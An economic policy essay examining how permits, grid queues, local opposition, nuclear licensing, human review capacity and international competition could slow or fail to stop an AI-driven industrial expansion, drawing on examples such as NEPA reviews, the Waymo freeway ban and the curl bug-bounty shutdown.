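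A company that wants to open a factory run by robots needs permits from the city and perhaps from a national agency. A licensed engineer has to sign the plans, and an inspector has to certify that the finished building is safe. Even where no rule forbids the robots, the company may hold back because it would be liable if one injured a visitor. Each application also needs the attention of someone who can judge it.

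The effect of such requirements on growth depends on whether they delay projects, cap their number or forbid them. Suppose every factory needs a two-year review and the agency can handle any number of applications. Companies would apply two years ahead, and the economy would start its expansion two years late but then grow as fast as it otherwise would. A predictable wait for a permit costs less than an equal wait during construction, because the company hasn't bought the steel yet. If the agency can review only 100 factories a year, however, companies can add only 100 a year, and growth of 30 percent a year soon becomes impossible unless each factory gets much bigger. In a fast-growing economy, the number of reviews an agency can complete would therefore matter more than how long each one takes, although public debate is mostly about how long they take.

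### Environmental reviews, grid queues and neighbors

The best-measured permit process in the United States is review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which since 1970 has required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before approving them. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026) reports that 91 percent of about 32,000 energy-related reviews took the lightest form, which agencies finish in days or weeks. The heaviest form, an environmental impact statement, makes up about 1 percent of all reviews, according to the White House's *New Data Shows Biden-Harris Administration Improved Speed of Federal Permitting* (2025). The median statement issued in 2024 took 2.2 years, 28 percent less than in 2020 (Council on Environmental Quality, *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)*, 2025). The legal limit is now two years, or three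 for unusually complex projects.

The Center for Progressive Reform, which campaigns for strong regulation, concludes that environmental reviews are rarely the main cause of delay. Zapatka and Landau likewise point to financing, understaffed agencies and supply chains. They also cite a finding that fewer than 5 percent of the wind and solar projects built between 2010 and 2021 needed a full environmental impact statement. That figure probably understates the burden, because it leaves out projects that developers abandoned or never proposed. About 95 percent of US solar capacity is also on private land, where federal review usually doesn't apply, but a long power line often can't avoid federal land. Projects that require a full statement also tend to be the largest, which a rapid industrial expansion would need most.

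Waits to connect to the grid are longer. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the typical US power project completed in 2023 took five years from connection request to operation, up from less than two years for projects completed before 2008. About 2,300 gigawatts of proposed plants and batteries were waiting at the end of 2024, nearly twice the capacity of every power plant in the country. Most will never be built; only 13 percent of the capacity that joined the queue between 2000 and 2019 was operating by the end of 2024.

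Part of this wait is for analysis, which cheap cognitive labor can speed up. Before connecting a plant, engineers have to calculate whether it would overload any lines. In one test, software from the company Pearl Street reproduced in ten days a study that had taken the Midwest's grid operator nearly two years. Another part comes from the rules of the queue. Britain's queue had passed 700 gigawatts when the grid operator stopped serving projects in order of application. In December 2025 it gave priority to about 280 gigawatts of projects that were ready to build and fitted national energy plans. The rest of the wait is for construction, which software and rule changes can't replace. A plant that would overload a line has to wait until a new one is built.

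Neighbors can stop a project even when engineers and national officials want it. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks opposition to data centers, found that local opposition blocked 18 billion dollars' worth of US projects and delayed another 46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. In the next three months, blocked and delayed projects totaled 98 billion. The blocked projects were a small part of the industry's investment, which runs to hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and some of them reappeared elsewhere. After the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of a large data center in August 2025, the developer kept the site, dropped the city's water from its plans, and continued under the county's rules. But the rapid rise in opposition suggests that an economy building ten times as much would meet far more of it.

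### Nuclear plants and driverless cars

A society can keep a technology scarce for decades. US regulators, for example, approved no new nuclear reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. Regulation was one reason, but demand for electricity also grew slowly after the 1970s, interest rates rose, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island frightened the public.

The gap ended with two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The owner applied for a license in 2008 and received it in 2012, and the second reactor began operating in 2024. Licensing took four of those sixteen years. Regulation also lengthened the construction that followed, because builders had to document their work to nuclear standards and get approval for design changes.

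The rules have recently loosened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months. That December its staff finished the safety review of TerraPower's Wyoming reactor in about 18 months instead of the 27 originally planned. At that speed, even nuclear licensing would cause only a moderate delay, and companies would spend most of their time on construction.

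Officials can also withdraw permission in a day, as California did with Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. On November 11, 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's cars from freeways after three of them drove into a construction closure on Highway 101 and another apparently tried to get around a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt in the construction zone, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) reports that the department acted because similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and repairs, and that it will lift the order once Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

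*Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the order applied only in California, but that Waymo stopped freeway driving in all five areas where the service had been available, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. No official in those cities had asked the company to stop. The same software drives every car, so a fault that one state discovers is a legal and commercial risk everywhere Waymo operates.

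Waymo's safety record did not prevent the ban. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. But the department was judging whether the cars could be trusted near road workers, which an overall crash rate does not measure. An AI system that outperforms people overall may still lose permission over one kind of mistake that people rarely make. The ban is a small limit so far, since the taxis still run on city streets and a software fix could end it.

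### More applications than anyone can read

Human review behaves like a queue. Suppose an office has ten examiners who can each decide five applications a week, or 50 in total. If 40 arrive each week, applicants get answers quickly. Now suppose AI makes applications so easy to write that 100 arrive each week. The office still decides only 50, so after a year 2,600 applications are waiting, and a new one will wait a year for its turn.

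The number of useful approvals may even fall. Suppose 20 of the original 40 applications deserve approval, but only six of the additional 60 do. If the examiners pick applications to review at random, they now approve an average of 13 good ones a week instead of 20.

Delays also grow well before the office reaches its limit. If applications arrive at random and some take longer than others, a standard approximation for the average time to a decision is

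1/(capacity − arrivals).

If capacity is 50 applications a week, the average delay is a tenth of a week when 40 arrive each week and a full week when 49 do. A rise of less than a quarter in applications therefore makes the delay ten times as long.

Software projects were among the first to face this problem. The developers of curl, a free program that billions of devices use to transfer data, used to pay rewards for reports of security flaws. By 2025 only about one report in twenty described a real flaw. Chatbots had made up many of the others, which looked plausible, and checking a report could take several members of the small team from half an hour to three hours. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, ended the rewards in January 2026. Companies have a milder version of this problem. In 2025 Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineers' work, compared more than 1,200 teams.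 Developers on teams that used AI heavily completed 98 percent more code changes, but each change took 91 percent longer to review. These teams still got more done, so review was slowing them but not yet setting a fixed limit on their output.

Scientific conferences have expanded review instead. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, received 21,575 papers in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2020, and its organizers recruited over 20,000 reviewers. Conferences can do this because people who submit papers can also review them. Review quality is harder to maintain. Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that AI had written 21 percent of the reviews for another large conference, ICLR, in late 2025.

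Courts cannot expand so easily. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, cite a rough prediction by the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel that AI will increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold. Judges' time would then limit how many disputes the courts could settle. A similar increase has already happened in debt collection, where the number of US lawsuits rose from 1.7 million in 1993 to about four million in 2013 as technology made it cheap to buy old debts and sue over them. Some courts got through more cases by leaving them to assistants or by running what critics call "judgeless courtrooms", with loose standards of evidence, so the cases were reviewed less carefully.

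Lawsuits and permit disputes are also contests, so cheap labor on one side creates work for the other. Curl and colleagues note that merger agreements grew from 35 to 88 pages between 1996 and 2016, even though computers had made them easier to draft. By late 2025, a British service called Objector was charging residents 45 pounds for AI-written objections to building plans. A developer can use AI to answer each objection in minutes, but a planning officer still has to decide who is right.

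### How much of the checking can AI do?

AI can also check work. In the example above, suppose a screening program rejects 90 percent of the bad applications and wrongly rejects 5 percent of the good ones. About 32 of the 100 weekly applications then reach the examiners, who have time for 50. They approve nearly 25 good ones a week, more than before AI. Who makes the final decision need not change, except that somebody has to hear appeals from good applicants whom the program rejected. Stenberg, who objected to reports that nobody had checked, welcomed a list of suspected errors that a researcher had found with AI tools in 2025, and it led to about 50 corrections in curl.

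AI can also prepare each decision. If it does half the work on a case, a reviewer can decide twice as many cases, and if it does 80 percent, five times as many. To keep up with the litigation Arbel predicts, judges would have to delegate half to four fifths of their work on each case to AI. They could delegate much of it by having AI summarize filings and search for precedents. But the more of the work AI does, the less the judge knows about the case, and if judges sign recommendations they haven't read, human approval is only a formality.

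An easier way for human reviewers to cover more projects is to approve designs instead of individual projects. Aviation regulators certify a type of aircraft once, and the manufacturer can then build thousands of copies under routine inspection. US environmental law has a weaker version, in which an agency studies a whole program or region and later reviews of individual sites build on that study. Zapatka and Landau found that these site reviews were faster than full ones, though their figures exclude the time spent on the first study. Agencies had used either the broad study or the site reviews that build on it in only about 12 percent of the more demanding reviews for low-carbon energy. Design approval would work well for an expansion that consists mostly of copies of the same factory, but local conditions such as water supply and flood risk would still need separate checks.

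Other approvals serve purposes that better checking would not meet. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk at the World Bank, Narayanan asks whether a decision's legitimacy comes from the procedure behind it or the competence of whoever makes it. If it comes from competence, people should accept an AI inspector once it misses fewer cracks than a human inspector. But a defendant facing prison may also want a judge whom other citizens can hold to account. Curl and colleagues oppose replacing judges with AI on moral grounds and because the US Constitution probably requires human judges in federal courts. They are more open to AI arbitration when both parties freely choose it, since that would leave human judges more time for serious cases.

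Keeping humans in charge of such decisions need not cost much. According to Curl and colleagues, the federal courts cost 9.4 billion dollars a year, and Arbel expects they would need to double their capacity. Even if that doubled their cost, the increase would be about 0.03 percent of US output. Arbel doubts this will happen, because Congress has found it hard to agree on new judgeships. Society can also create new kinds of approvers. In the 1960s, American doctors and nurses established the role of nurse practitioner, who may do some work once reserved for doctors. Human attention is scarce in these cases mainly because institutions have not decided to supply more of it.

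### The case for lasting limits

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the best-known argument that institutions will keep AI's effects gradual. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* describes the steps between a new capability and its effect on society. Developers first have to turn a method into a product, then users have to learn to work with it, and finally organizations and laws have to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, according to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*.

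Kapoor and Narayanan argue that better AI does not shorten the last stages much, because the limits lie outside the AI system, and that many of these limits should exist. Earlier waves of technology have already sped up the easy parts of most jobs, so what remains slow is often held back by regulation or other external constraints. US air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of not modernizing it have become obvious. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they blame the US government's weakened ability to act on decades of accumulating "veto points", places in the process where one party can stop a decision.

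The argument explains well why a very capable model can leave an industry unchanged for years. But it doesn't measure how the speed of institutional change depends on what is at stake, and its evidence comes from technologies that were expected to raise output far less than tenfold. Kapoor and Narayanan say that their thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves. It is also unclear how much regulation contributes to slow growth. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* cites research finding that federal regulation alone cannot explain why fewer American firms now start up and grow quickly.

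Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is more likely to delay explosive growth than to block it. They expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear energy. Countries wanted the bomb so badly that treaties only slowed its spread, but they could tolerate giving up nuclear power. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI is more like the bomb because it could bring both enormous wealth and military advantage. They also expect training a capable system to require less and less computing, so enforcing a ban would eventually require surveillance on a scale nobody has attempted.

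Their main historical comparison is England's attempt to keep the machinery of the Industrial Revolution to itself. England banned the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers, but from the 1780s to the 1840s people smuggled both out, until Parliament repealed the bans. This shows that it is hard for a country to keep a valuable technology from foreigners who want it. It is weak evidence about countries that restrict a technology at home because their own citizens fear it, as happened with nuclear power. The comparison with arms control also applies better to AI software than to its use in industry, because people can copy a model secretly but can't hide a steelworks from inspectors or neighbors.

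### When rules give way

History contains examples for both sides.

| Rule | Pressure to loosen it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| German environmental review of gas import terminals | Loss of Russian gas in 2022 | Parliament allowed officials to skip impact assessments; a terminal opened ten months after the invasion of Ukraine |
| US export controls on encryption | Online commerce in the 1990s | Courts and the government rolled them back by about 2000 |
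| US ban on civilian supersonic flight over land | Faster travel | In force from 1973; the president ordered its repeal in 2025 |
| EU approval of genetically modified crops | Higher yields | Farmers can still grow only one such crop, which the EU approved in 1998 |

Germany relaxed its rules within months because everybody faced the same shortage at once, and voters would have felt the effects of delay in a cold winter. The other two long-lasting rules caused losses that were large in total but hard to see. Passengers don't notice the absence of a flight that has never existed, although people near an airport would notice a sonic boom. If this pattern holds, rules against robot factories would be most durable while the gains were only a forecast, and would weaken once another country was visibly getting rich.

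Environmental review in the United States falls between these cases. *The Price of Speed* (Xuereb, 2026) describes how, after 55 years, the Supreme Court, the Trump administration and members of both parties in Congress moved to cut it back in 2025. The administration repealed the general regulations under the National Environmental Policy Act, and the Interior Department said it would complete impact statements within a month instead of about two years, according to E&E News' *Mixed results for Trump's fossil energy permitting sprint*. Judges have also become more willing to let approvals stand. NAEP, an association of environmental professionals, found that agencies won 92 percent of the 13 decisions it counted after the Supreme Court's ruling.

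On November 19, 2026, the Senate voted 62 to 33 to pass a bill that would speed up federal permits (Chastain, 2026, *Senate Passes Permitting Reform Bill, Sending It to the House*). The bill would tighten deadlines and limit access to the courts, and critics warn that agencies would then overlook environmental harm (Steven Jones, 2026, *Senate Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle*). Even if the House agrees, the bill will not remove state rules or local opposition. Hurried reviews may also provoke a backlash if one misses something serious.

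### Would one permissive country be enough?

Binder accepts that regulation will slow the industrial expansion he predicts but thinks stopping it would be very hard, because someone would allow it. If one American state bans the robots, he argues, the factories will move to another. If the United States refuses them and China does not, China will soon have a far larger industrial base. An agreement between the two would have to bind every other country as well, and countries would always be tempted to break it.

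If countries with a tenth of world output allow full automation and grow by 30 percent a year, while the rest grow by 2 percent, world growth is at first only 4.8 percent. After nine years, the permissive countries produce half of world output, and world growth is 16 percent. If the permissive countries start with only a hundredth of world output, they need about 19 years to reach the same point. Refusal by most of the world would therefore delay explosive growth by one or two decades, as long as the permissive countries could expand on their own.

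Competition does not reliably lead strict jurisdictions to loosen their rules. China has built more than 50 nuclear reactors since 2000, but the United States didn't seriously speed up its licensing until the mid-2020s. Arizona and Utah both experimented with letting companies not owned by lawyers offer legal services. Between 2022 and 2025, Curl and colleagues report, the number of authorized companies rose from 19 to 136 in Arizona but fell from 39 to 11 in Utah, which tightened its conditions. Utah's regulator had received only 20 complaints in total. However, Binder's argument requires only that some places loosen their rules, as Arizona did, because it is about where growth happens and not whether every place takes part.

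The weaker assumption is that a permissive country could expand alone. Few countries have all the industries that robots and their factories require, and at present none can make the most advanced chips without foreign machines. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that limits on nuclear weapons were enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a requirement that is hard to avoid, and they see no equivalent for AI software. For now, an industrial expansion has a similar requirement, because it depends on the few companies that make advanced chips and the machines that print them. As long as those companies remain few, a handful of governments could hold back a small country that permitted the expansion. They could not do the same to China, which already has most of the other industries and is trying to build the missing ones.
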